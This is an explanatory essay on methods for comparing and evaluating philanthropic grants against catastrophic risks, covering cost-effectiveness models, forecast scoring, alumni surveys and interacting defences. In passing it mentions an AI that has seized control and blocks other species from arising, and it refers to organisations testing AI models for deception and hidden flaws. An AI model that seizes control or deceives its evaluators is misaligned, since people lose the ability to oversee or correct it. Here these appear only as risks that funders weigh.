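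The size of the future can change how a funder ranks risk projects, because the projects may prevent different kinds of loss. If they all prevented the same kind, a larger future would multiply the value of each project equally and leave their order unchanged. But Shiller noted that, with the default settings, much of the value of work on biological risks and natural disasters came from preventing smaller disasters that humanity would survive. A longer future makes preventing extinction more valuable but adds little to the value of preventing those disasters.

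Extinction may not be equally bad in every case either. Grilo and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed whether another intelligent species would evolve if humans died out. A pandemic would leave that possibility open, but Grilo pointed out that an AI that had taken control would not allow another species to take over. If the new species would recover half of the value lost, removing a basis point of pandemic extinction risk would be worth half as much as removing a basis point of AI takeover risk.

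Some kinds of work did not fit the model. Rethink Priorities assumed that a project changes the risk for a few decades at most and does not affect later risk. Shiller acknowledged that this misrepresents a pause in AI development, which might lower the risk now and raise it later. The software also drew each input independently of the others. Rethink Priorities warned that this could be decisive, because the expected value of reducing existential risk could be massively negative if projects are more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would expand fastest.

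### Dividing a budget between worldviews

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among other funds using a successor to the 2023 model. Three of those funds work on catastrophic risk: Longview's funds for AI and for nuclear weapons policy, and Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity. Rethink Priorities scores all three in expected years of life saved by averting catastrophes. Donors can enter their own assumptions in a companion tool, Donor Compass.

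The researchers first estimate how many years of life each fund would save in each of six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years away. They then score the funds under 14 worldviews, which differ in how much weight they give to later periods, to animals and to the risk of doing harm, among other things. Finally, the model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million among the funds, $2 million at a time, and lowers a fund's score each time it receives money.

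Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI fund starts with a score of 10, which falls by 5% with each $2 million it receives, while the biosecurity fund starts with a score of 8. After $10 million, the AI fund's score is 7.7, so the next $2 million goes to biosecurity. The 2023 model gave only one figure for each project, at the current margin, so under that model the whole budget would have gone to AI.

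The worldviews rank the funds differently, so Rethink Priorities uses several rules to combine the worldviews. One rule treats them as parties bargaining over the budget. The researchers used nine rules at launch and, according to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, six by November 2026. The final allocation is a weighted average of the allocations these rules produce.

Views about AI also affect the scores of funds that don't work on it. In the version launched in May, if a worldview included a 20% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, the score of every fund working on something else fell by 20%, because the catastrophe might undo the fund's achievements. In the current version, users can also enter a multiplier for other ways AI might help or hinder each fund. For example, a donor who expects AI to speed up vaccine research might raise the biosecurity fund's score.

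The split between the three risk funds depends heavily on how the researchers divide the total risk of extinction among AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities considers this division "genuinely uncertain" and warns that small changes in it can move a significant part of the money. The weight given to the distant future also matters. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities confirmed that if a worldview gives any meaningful weight to the period beyond 500 years, that period accounts for the vast majority of the value of averting an existential catastrophe. Some of the 14 worldviews give that period no weight, so it does not determine the whole allocation.

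Nick Laing, a commenter, worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, and that this could affect a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. Marcus Davis, the head of Rethink Priorities, disputed this description of the team and doubted that any organisation in the field was unbiased. He had published the assumptions so that critics could identify the ones they thought were wrong. Laing replied that his concern was about who makes the choices.

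A more direct concern for a funder comparing risk strategies is that Longview, which runs two of the three risk funds, has given grants to Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities discloses this and carries out its analyses independently. It also says advances in AI have made complex modelling much more feasible, though the contested inputs still come from its staff and the experts they consult.

### The chance that one strategy beats another

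Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared AI safety with research on resilient foods, such as mushrooms, that people could produce with little or no sunlight. A nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with smoke and ruin harvests around the world. The foods might then prevent a famine from causing a permanent collapse of civilisation. Since an AI catastrophe could also destroy humanity's long-term prospects, the two can be compared by the long-term harm that each dollar averts.

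*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* compares spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety. One version of its model, which takes some of its inputs from a survey of researchers who study catastrophic risk, gave a 98% chance that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods. The chance fell to 84% for the 100 millionth dollar spent on the foods, by which time the cheapest opportunities would be gone.

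The 84% figure doesn't show which strategy has the higher expected value, which is what a funder who wants the most expected benefit needs to know. Suppose resilient foods are worth 2 units in every simulation, while AI safety is worth 1 unit in 84% of them and 100 units in the other 16%. Resilient foods win in 84% of simulations, but AI safety is worth 16.84 units on average, more than eight times as much. This matters especially when a few extreme cases might supply most of the expected value, as in Rethink Priorities' simulations.

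Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) had earlier made the same kind of comparison in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, for preparations against a worldwide loss of electricity, for example after an extreme solar storm. AI safety came out ahead only when they set four inputs to pessimistic values at once in one version of the model, or seven in the other. They still concluded that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total. The two conclusions are compatible because the first few million dollars in a neglected field can do more good than the next few million in a larger one.

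Having to change four inputs at once is less reassuring than it sounds, because the same people chose all of them and may have erred in the same direction each time. Denkenberger works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which develops resilient foods, and so has a stake in the answer. NunoSempere found ALLFED's research hard to model because its value in a crisis would depend on ALLFED being heard and on somebody else carrying out the plans. This step, adoption, was also the weak point of the protective suit.

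The AI side of these comparisons is now out of date. Funders have greatly increased spending on AI safety since 2022, which should lower the value of the next dollar. But AI has advanced much faster than many people expected. Someone who now thinks dangerous systems are close would estimate a higher near-term risk from AI and fewer years in which a nuclear winter might come first. These changes affect the comparison in opposite ways, so a funder would have to rerun the model with new inputs before using either percentage.

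### Units for similar programmes

A funder can avoid estimating existential risk by measuring how much research a programme produces. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains researchers, published models that estimate the benefit of training and outreach programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is roughly a year of work by a research scientist of average ability. The models weight research by the person's ability, the relevance of the topic and how far in the future the work takes place. They count only the difference a programme makes to its participants' research.

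*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies this unit to a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a student group at a leading university and undergraduate research stipends. A companion analysis covers programmes for professionals: a prize competition on detecting hidden flaws in AI models, and a workshop and a social event at a large machine-learning conference. The programmes for professionals compared well with paying researchers directly, though this result is tentative.

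A unit this specific lets readers check the details. One reader asked why five years of funding for a single research scientist counted as 87 adjusted years of research, when the same support for a doctoral student counted as about 8. Another reader ran the published code to trace a tenfold difference. This reader found that the average setting for ability was one, and asked where the extra factor came from. A funder would want these questions answered before relying on the ranking, because an unexplained factor of ten could easily reverse it.

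The unit also leaves out every benefit other than technical research. One of the programmes, the Atlas Fellowship, mainly taught students to reason well and had broader aims, so the model counts only part of its intended benefits. The 2023 figures are also less informative now, because a year of one person's work becomes a poorer measure of research as AI systems do more of the research themselves.

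Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a unit for videos about AI safety. They called the project early work on a "GiveWell for AI Safety", and began with videos because viewing figures were easier to obtain than evidence about policy or technical research. They score each video as follows and divide by what it cost:

**Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of the message**

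Audience quality reflects how important it is to reach these particular viewers. Fidelity is how accurately the video conveys its message, and alignment is how closely that message matches what the evaluators want people to learn.

For example, a commenter applied the first three terms to a 27-minute film with 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent about 4.6 million minutes watching. The commenter used the film's $20,000 prize as its cost and got 228 minutes per dollar. But the film may have cost more than that to make. If it cost $100,000, the figure falls to 46.

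Costs also had a large effect on the ranking. Rational Animations, which makes animated films, ranked only eighth, both with and without the quality adjustments. According to Abramovitch, it was spending more than all the other channels combined. The quality terms rest on the evaluators' judgment, and halving all three cuts a channel's score to an eighth. To help rate the creator Robert Miles, Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people, in varying words, who their favourite AI safety creator was.

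Several readers objected that minutes watched are the wrong thing to count if the aim is for people to act afterwards. A viewer's fortieth minute may also be worth less than the first, so one reader suggested counting the logarithm of the minutes instead. Another worry was that a channel could raise its score by buying cheap advertising. Abramovitch replied that advertisements do not work very well for videos that few people find on their own.

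Mox promoted its planned three-month fellowship for twenty video makers using an estimate of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. That estimate is for existing AI safety videos, so it would apply to the fellowship only if newly trained creators got about as many viewer minutes per dollar as existing creators.

### Converting research years into viewer minutes

Suppose a funder has $1 million to spend on either videos or a fellowship. At 120 viewer minutes per dollar, the videos would get 120 million minutes of viewing. If each viewer watches ten hours in total, the videos would reach 200,000 people. The fellowship costs $50,000 per person, so it would train 20 people. All these numbers are invented except the 120 minutes per dollar.

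To compare the two, the funder has to convert viewer minutes into research years. If one viewer in 10,000 becomes a safety researcher because of the videos, and each new researcher does ten quality-adjusted years of work, the videos produce 20 researchers and 200 research years, at $5,000 per year. If a quarter of the fellows become researchers because of the fellowship, it produces five researchers and 50 research years, at $20,000 per year. Under these assumptions, the videos are four times as cost-effective.

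But if only one viewer in a million becomes a researcher, the videos produce two research years at $500,000 each, and the fellowship is 25 times as cost-effective. The two are equally cost-effective if one viewer in 40,000 does. Carefully measuring watch time or modeling the fellowship in detail doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than that. As NunoSempere observed, comparing quantities of different proxies requires either judging their relative value or directly estimating the risk they reduce, which the proxies were supposed to avoid.

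The conversion also leaves out much of what the videos are meant to do. If they make voters more concerned about AI and a safety law passes as a result, the funder needs a second exchange rate, between viewer minutes and laws. Pandemic equipment produces neither research nor viewers, so the funder has to go back to years of life or basis points to compare it with the fellowship.

A funder can still use the break-even rate to decide what to investigate. A rate of one viewer in 40,000 is too low to detect by surveying viewers, but the funder could ask new safety researchers what first drew them to the field. Many already name Robert Miles's videos, although some of these researchers might have entered the field without them.

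## Judging past grants by their results

Funders can also evaluate past grants by checking the early steps in each grant's theory of change, since the absence of a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a grant helped. For example, after funding a fellowship, a funder can ask whether the organisers ran it, whether the fellows did good research, whether anyone used that research, and whether the fellows would have done the same work without the grant.

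A progress report usually shows whether the fellowship took place. To judge the research, the funder needs someone who knows the subject, and to learn how it was used, the funder has to ask people outside the programme. Nobody can observe what the fellows would otherwise have done, so the funder has to infer it from the fellows' own reports or from similar people who did not take part.

Even checking whether grantees did what they promised can mislead. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's follow-up on its own grants programme, describes a team that developed a method for complex clinical trials and showed it to American and European drug regulators. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety research. A funder that checked only the original milestones might record the project as abandoned, but one worried about AI might value the new work more than the old.

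### Scoring predictions about grants

Open Philanthropy asked its grantmakers to predict the results of their grants. One prediction gave a grantee a 70% chance of having staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

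Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a grantmaker gives an 80% chance that a grantee will hire a director by June. The prediction scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the grantee does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

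Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217. Untrained volunteers in the first year of a large forecasting tournament scored about 0.21, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150, but they answered different questions and could revise their forecasts.

The predictions were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the grantmakers expected. The clearest exception was events given a chance above 90%, which happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these predictions. However, Charles Dillon, a reader, pointed out that events at the bottom of the scale happened more often than predicted, and that several small signs of overconfidence add up. Prieto then fitted a line to the results and agreed that the fit gave stronger evidence of overconfidence.

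A funder choosing between grants needs both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to distinguish promising grants from poor ones. About half of the predicted events happened, so a grantmaker who said 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would have had no resolution. Open Philanthropy scored 0.037 for resolution, out of a possible 0.25. Perfect calibration would have improved its Brier score only to about 0.213, so nearly all the room for improvement was in resolution. One likely reason for the low resolution is that staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes.

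GiveWell found a similar pattern in programmes with much better evidence. Of the 660 forecasts it made about its grants between 2021 and 2023, 198 had resolved by the time of its review, *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Events that its researchers considered 10% to 20% likely, averaging 17%, happened 25% of the time. Events they considered likely happened slightly less often than they expected.

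GiveWell also learned that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timing. In January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a water chlorination programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers. That April, GiveWell had too little new data to update the estimate, so it could not yet score the forecast.

Both sets of results cover only scored predictions. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could favour easy questions or interpret an ambiguous result generously. Staff often left predictions unscored until the grant came up for renewal, so the 743 scored predictions are not a random sample.

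Accurate predictions about milestones are also weak evidence that the grants reduced risk. A grantmaker could correctly predict that a fellowship would train 20 people, even if all of them would have become safety researchers anyway. A grantmaker who gives a policy group a 2% chance of success gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 if the group fails, even though the grant achieved nothing. The score would be the same whether the grant was a good bet or a bad one.

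*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a 2026 study, predicts a later step, whether anyone uses the work. It compares AI safety projects by the chance that, by the end of 2028, a named outsider will take a costly and publicly documented action that relies on the project's new work. For the campaign group ControlAI, that action is a sitting parliamentarian signing its public statement. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it is a leading AI company or a government institute documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation.

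A donor who asks the same question about many projects can compare the forecasts directly. But a signature requires much less of a politician than a new testing method requires of an AI company, so projects with equal probabilities may differ in value. The question is also poorly suited to awareness campaigns and shared workspaces.

### Reviewing a fund's grants one by one

In 2021 an outside reviewer checked the outcomes of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in late 2018 and early 2019. The reviewer searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, without contacting most of them, and compared the findings with the purpose of the grant. The review excluded five grants worth $195,000 because of conflicts of interest. The results for the other 23 were as follows.

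| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants met expectations, but they account for only 41% of the money. The reviewer could find very little about the projects that received another 36%. Some of those grantees had done work that was unpublished or hard to find, so counting them all as failures would have been wrong.

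The categories are also relative to what each grant's funder expected, so they are hard to add up. A modest project that did what it promised and a project that changed the field both count as successes. One reader remarked that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the total value. Readers also disagreed about what a good result would look like. The reviewer was a little disappointed by the success rate, while another reader thought so many successes might mean that the fund was taking too few risks.

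A $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, whose safety videos came up in the previous section, was among those that did better than expected. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. The reviewer was still unsure whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor, or had changed society more broadly.

The reviewer kept most individual assessments private. Many grantees were individuals who had taken on risky projects in good faith, and a negative review based on a quick search could hurt them even if it was wrong. The fund faces the same problem when it reports on its own grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 grants that the fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023. Of the recipients, 52 asked the fund not to publish reports about them, so outsiders evaluating the fund can't see those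 grants.

### The video game dispute

In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for a video game about the stop-button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. After the project produced little, a critic used it to argue that the fund needed a thorough review of seven years of grants, and that donors expected analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's.

The fund manager who had evaluated the grant agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said they would probably not make it again. But the manager argued that most young software companies produce nothing, that $100,000 pays for only about two to five months of engineering at market rates, and that the fund had made the grant when money was unusually plentiful. The manager also said that nobody could offer GiveWell's standard of rigour for work on the long-term future, and that donors who wanted it should not give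 to the fund.

Participants then discussed whether even a finished game would have helped. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One participant knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. The fund manager knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game. The manager thought it was probably worth more than $100,000 and guessed that one or two people would name it if Open Philanthropy asked about it in a survey.

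One or two people are easy to miss in a survey of a few hundred. But if a safety researcher's career is worth more than $100,000 to the funder, one additional researcher would justify the cost of such a game. A lack of visible results is therefore weak evidence against a project that reaches many people and changes very few of them, but much stronger evidence against one that never reached an audience.

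### When funders choose the examples

Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute as they see fit, a practice called regranting. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), described three of the best results. The largest grant of the three was $143,200 to the group that became Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The group later published several papers and raised $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

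Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got the later funding anyway, and credited Manifund with helping it start several months sooner. This is much less than crediting Manifund with everything Timaeus has done. If the early money let Timaeus start four months sooner, its direct effect was roughly four months of extra work.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, received $37,000 and grew from 26,000 to 51,000 subscribers. It was already growing, so the grant did not cause all of the growth. But one of the experts who funded it found that philanthropists and advertisers were nervous about China, which is some reason to think that others would not have paid.

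The third project was an annual review of AI safety research, which received $9,000 from two of Manifund's experts. The 2024 edition appeared but got about half as many upvotes as the previous one, and a planned version for policymakers did not appear. Richardson would still have supported the grant. Neel Nanda, one of the two funders, was less enthusiastic.

These three projects received $189,200 from the programme. Manifund has now distributed $5.1 million in 331 grants, so the three projects account for under 4% of the money. Richardson wrote the review partly to attract donors, which is a good reason to ask about the other grants before treating these as typical.

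*Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a more recent selection. Manifund had an AI system rank all its past regrants and took several of its "top hits" from that ranking. It also estimated that one company it had supported had raised about $20 million, and took this to imply a roughly tenfold return in impact. Raising money shows that investors expect the company to succeed, but it doesn't show that the company has made a catastrophe less likely.

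### Asking people what changed their careers

To judge grants for recruitment and training, funders can survey the people they hoped to influence. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy invited people whom it or its advisers thought likely to have especially valuable careers to complete a detailed survey. Most of them were already working on or interested in long-term risks. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports up to 217 answers to each question.

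The survey began with open questions, so that respondents would not simply credit the programmes on a list. They named anything that had raised their expected positive impact above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, and then picked the four most important factors. Many named a parent or their own altruism. They later rated how much each of 34 specific organisations, publications and groups had helped or hindered them.

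University groups did well. Open Philanthropy later reported that they were one of the two most common ways into promising careers in reducing existential risk, accounting for about 9% to 23%. Respondents to the 2020 survey gave the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard 40% to 55% of the credit they gave to all local and university groups.

A similar survey in 2023 had 329 respondents. Asya Bergal, who makes grants in this area for Coefficient Giving, reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that 60% of them named at least one programme her team was funding among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group, and 20% named 80,000 Hours.

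These surveys are good evidence that recruitment can influence careers, but they can't show the net effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university group persuades ten students to enter the field and puts off ten others who would have entered without it. A survey of people in the field would find the ten who credit the group but not the ten it put off, even though the group has not changed the size of the field. Rose acknowledged that the 2020 survey consisted mainly of success stories and would miss most people who had turned away.

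The choice of respondents can also favour the funder's own programmes. Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited people they knew, and they were more likely to know people who had attended conferences and fellowships that Open Philanthropy paid for. The results for 80,000 Hours varied with who was asked. When it surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% called it the most influential of the resources connected with effective altruism, three times the share who put it in their top four in the 2023 survey. The questions differed, but a survey of an organisation's users also leaves out people it never reached.

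Open Philanthropy also gave some respondents' answers more weight than others'. OpenAI ranked much higher in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking, because it had run the survey and knew who gave each answer. It published only the top ten influences on each measure, partly to avoid damaging organisations that had scored poorly for reasons unrelated to their quality.

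### What people say would have happened anyway

Participants' own estimates of what they would have done otherwise are often the only direct evidence of counterfactual impact. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of those asked about a publication, 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Another 10% said the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months.

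The 78% is hard to use because it includes people who answered "possibly". If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" a 70% chance, the programme's share of the credit could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how many people chose each answer. Alumni who left research may also have been less likely to reply. After a later survey with 123 respondents, MATS warned that the sample leaned heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and that their answers were subjective views, not a controlled estimate.

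An evaluator can apply a discount instead of relying on such answers. BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety, and nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people it has reached now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* assumes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, which gives BlueDot credit for nearly 100 careers. Assuming 2% would reduce that to about 20, and assuming 30% would raise it to about 300. Some of these people may also have attended MATS or spoken to an adviser at 80,000 Hours, so a funder who adds up each programme's claims could count one career several times.

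Counting careers also assumes that they reduce risk. Some alumni of safety programmes go on to work on capabilities, making AI more powerful. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a member of the MATS team said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, and ignoring what they would have done otherwise, the alumni do more harm than good only if an average capabilities researcher does over eight times as much harm as an average safety researcher does good. The MATS team member thought instead that one new safety researcher could make up for ten or even a hundred new capabilities researchers.

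Another commenter objected that earlier efforts to draw attention to AI risk had helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that, counting those companies, the efforts had probably done net harm. Bergal replied that anyone who blames recruitment for the companies should also credit it with the AI safety movement, without which the world would face the same risks less prepared. A survey of alumni cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how AI would have developed without any of them.

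### Comparing applicants on either side of a cut-off

A better way to estimate what would have happened anyway is to compare the later careers of applicants who scored just above a programme's cut-off with those of applicants who scored just below it. These two groups should be very similar when they apply, whereas accepted applicants as a whole are stronger than rejected ones to begin with. If the two groups' careers then diverge, the programme is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

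MATS now has much of the data for such a study. According to MATS (2026), it reviewed all its applications centrally for the first time in summer 2026. Previously, each research group had reviewed its own. About 2,200 people applied for around 120 places.

MATS has already used the scores to check its selection process. It let some applicants who scored below the cut-off advance to a later stage because they appeared to suit a particular research group. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked about 11% of them, compared with about 19% of the applicants who advanced normally. The score therefore seems to predict which applicants mentors want. Testing whether the fellowship changes careers would instead require following both groups for several years after the decision.

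Such a study would need many participants. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60 of the 100 applicants just above the cut-off work in AI safety three years later, compared with 45 of the 100 just below it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points. To detect an effect of 5 points reliably, the evaluator would need around 1,600 people in each group, more than ten times as many as MATS accepts in a cohort. Combining data from several programmes or years would increase the sample.

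Some rejected applicants also get into the programme later. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. If a quarter of the group just below the cut-off got in later, a true effect of 20 points would appear as 15. An evaluator can correct for this by recording who was admitted later.

Other rejected applicants will join a different fellowship. This is less of a problem for a funder, because the comparison then shows how much MATS adds to what those people could have found elsewhere. It also covers the relevant applicants if the funder is considering paying for more places, because those would go to people near the cut-off. But it doesn't measure how much MATS helps the strongest applicants.

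Funds could do the same with grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund approved half of the applications that it did not reject at first sight, so it turned down several hundred, some of them narrowly. Following up on the narrow rejections would show how many of those projects went ahead anyway.

### When a few grants produce most of the value

A study of applicants near a cut-off measures an average effect, which can hide the rare success that may matter most to a funder. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, attended MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. One such founder may be worth more than all the other fellows in a cohort. Accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes is known as hits-based giving.

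This approach makes a funder's record hard to interpret. If one grant in 20 is a large success, a funder that makes 40 grants will have no large successes 13% of the time (0.95^40). A funder twice as good at choosing would have a large success with one grant in ten. If each makes 40 grants, the weaker funder will have at least as many large successes as the better one about 26% of the time. With 200 grants each, this happens only about 4% of the time, but few funders make 200 comparable grants before the field changes. The successes also differ in size, so even a long record may depend on one or two grants.

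There is some evidence that impact is less concentrated than funders assume. Before the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy thought it plausible that a few recruitment efforts had had more than 100 times as much impact as the rest. In the survey, the best of the 34 influences scored about 40 times as high as the worst, and none received more than 10% of the points. But the scale made impact look more even than it is, because it limited how much credit each respondent could give. Someone whose whole career depended on one programme could say at most that it had "helped a lot", and could give that answer no more than three times.

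The best-known success in the field is MATS. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the program, then a side project by a few students at Stanford. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Berger reports that MATS now runs several cohorts of about 100 people a year and that, by MATS's own count, over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, whose wife has worked at MATS since December 2025, offers it as an example of how "early bets compound".

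The story shows that a small early grant can come before a very large success, but not how much such a success costs. If Open Philanthropy had to make 20 grants of this size to find one MATS, finding it cost $5 million, not counting the much larger sums MATS needed to grow. Without the grant, the students might have raised the money elsewhere or started a year later. Open Philanthropy also has to share the credit with later funders.

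Berger also writes that many of the most important grantees didn't look especially promising at first. This is a reason to make many small early grants, but also to doubt that the funder's skill at choosing grantees explains the result, since by this account nobody could have confidently picked out MATS in 2019.

Coefficient Giving tells prospective donors that well-chosen grants can meaningfully reduce the worst risks from AI, citing its ten years of experience and examples of past successes. To judge the funder's skill, a donor would need to see all its grants from the same years and what the grantmakers expected of each one at the time. If the grantmakers had given some grants a 5% chance of success, for example, the donor could check whether about one in 20 of those succeeded.

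### The cost of finding out

Evaluation takes money and time that could go to other grants. In the discussion of the video game, one participant suggested spending 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation. The 327 Long-Term Future Fund grants that Bergal and colleagues counted averaged about $37,000. Five percent of that is about $1,900, which might pay for a few days' work. That is enough time to read a final report and speak to the grantee, but not to trace who used the research. For the $36 million grant to Redwood, 5% would be $1.8 million.

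Evaluation is worth paying for if it could change what a funder does next. Suppose a funder spends $2 million a year on one fellowship, and a $100,000 study has a 20% chance of showing that another fellowship is 50% more cost-effective. Switching would then be worth an extra $1 million a year, so the study has an expected value of $200,000 in the first year alone. If the funder would keep supporting the same fellowship whatever the result, the study is worth nothing to that funder, although others might learn from it.

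A fund with many small grants can evaluate a random sample of them more thoroughly than it could evaluate all of them. With $200,000 to evaluate 100 grants, it could spend $10,000 on each of 20 instead of $2,000 on every one. Choosing at random prevents the fund from picking its favourites and gives a fair picture of how often ordinary grants work. But if each grant has a 1-in-20 chance of being a large success, a random sample of 20 has roughly a 36% chance of containing none. The fund should therefore also examine its apparent large successes, and report them separately so that nobody mistakes them for typical grants.

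## Strategies and funders whose effects depend on one another

Funders usually consider one grant at a time, whether they are estimating its effect in advance or reviewing it afterwards. Adding up the results gives the right total only if each grant's effect doesn't depend on the others, which is often not the case for catastrophic risk. Two defences against the same pandemic partly duplicate each other, and preventing a pandemic does less for the long-term future if AI destroys humanity anyway.

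### Layers of defence against one hazard

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides defences against extinction into three layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe for humanity to recover. Against an engineered virus, restricting access to dangerous information is prevention, stopping the outbreak from spreading is response, and maintaining isolated, self-sufficient shelters is resilience.

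A hazard has to get past all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed. If the layers fail with probability 10%, 50% and 20%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Halving any one of these probabilities lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Halving a second lowers it by another 0.25 points, and halving the third by another 0.125, for a total reduction of 0.875 points. A funder who separately valued three programmes that each halve one of the probabilities would credit each programme with 0.5 points, or 1.5 points in total, which is more than the whole risk.

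Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to compare layers by how many times they can halve each layer's failure probability. A five-point reduction halves the risk if it lowers the first layer's failure probability from 10% to 5%, but cuts the risk by only a tenth if it lowers the second layer's from 50% to 45%. Some layers are also nearly impossible to improve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, almost nothing can stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to detecting and deflecting asteroids and to securing food supplies.

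The best split also depends on the size of the budget. Suppose the first halving of a layer's failure rate costs $10 million for prevention, $15 million for response and $30 million for resilience, and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. A funder with $10 million should spend it all on prevention. A funder with $75 million can halve prevention's failure rate twice and the other two once each, which reduces the risk from 1% to a sixteenth of 1%. Spending the same money on prevention alone would pay for only three halvings and leave twice as much risk. Even with the best split, the cost per basis point of risk reduction rises from $200,000 for the first halving to $4.8 million for the last.

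These calculations assume that work on one layer does not affect the others, but travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow research on a treatment. Some problems also weaken several layers. If a regional war made international cooperation harder and raised each of the three failure probabilities by half, the chance of extinction would rise from 1% to about 3.4%. Preventing such a war could be worth more than strengthening any single layer, even though the war itself would not threaten humanity's survival.

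### Separate hazards

When humanity faces separate hazards, reducing one makes work on the others more valuable. If a 20% risk is the only threat, removing it raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, from 80% to 100%. If humanity also faces an independent 50% risk, removing the 20% risk raises the chance of survival by only 10 points, from 40% to 50%, because the second hazard would still destroy humanity in half of the cases where the first would have.

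The correction is small when the risks are small. With the 5% risk from AI and 1% risk from pandemics in the earlier example, removing the pandemic risk adds 0.95 percentage points instead of 1. The correction matters much more to a funder who thinks AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity's prospects, because every other risk programme is worth half as much as without that threat.

Other hazards can also affect how risk reductions rank. If two independent hazards carry risks of 50% and 20%, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving both by 0.8 points, while cutting the smaller by one point raises it by only 0.5. A funder who assessed each reduction without considering the other hazard would wrongly treat the two as equal.

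### Which catastrophes to avert

The interaction is reversed for catastrophes that make people poorer without ending humanity. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies disasters that reduce consumption, and measures the benefit of averting one by the largest share of consumption society would give up to do so.

In one simple example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless society averts them. If society faced only one, it would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. Facing both, it would give up 40% to avert either one, because people who expect to be poorer place a higher value on what they have left. To avert both, it would give up 60%, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate figures.

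Now suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because society would give up 40% to avert either catastrophe alone. After paying for one, however, society would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, which is less than the 35% it costs. Society should therefore avert exactly one of the two, even though they are identical.

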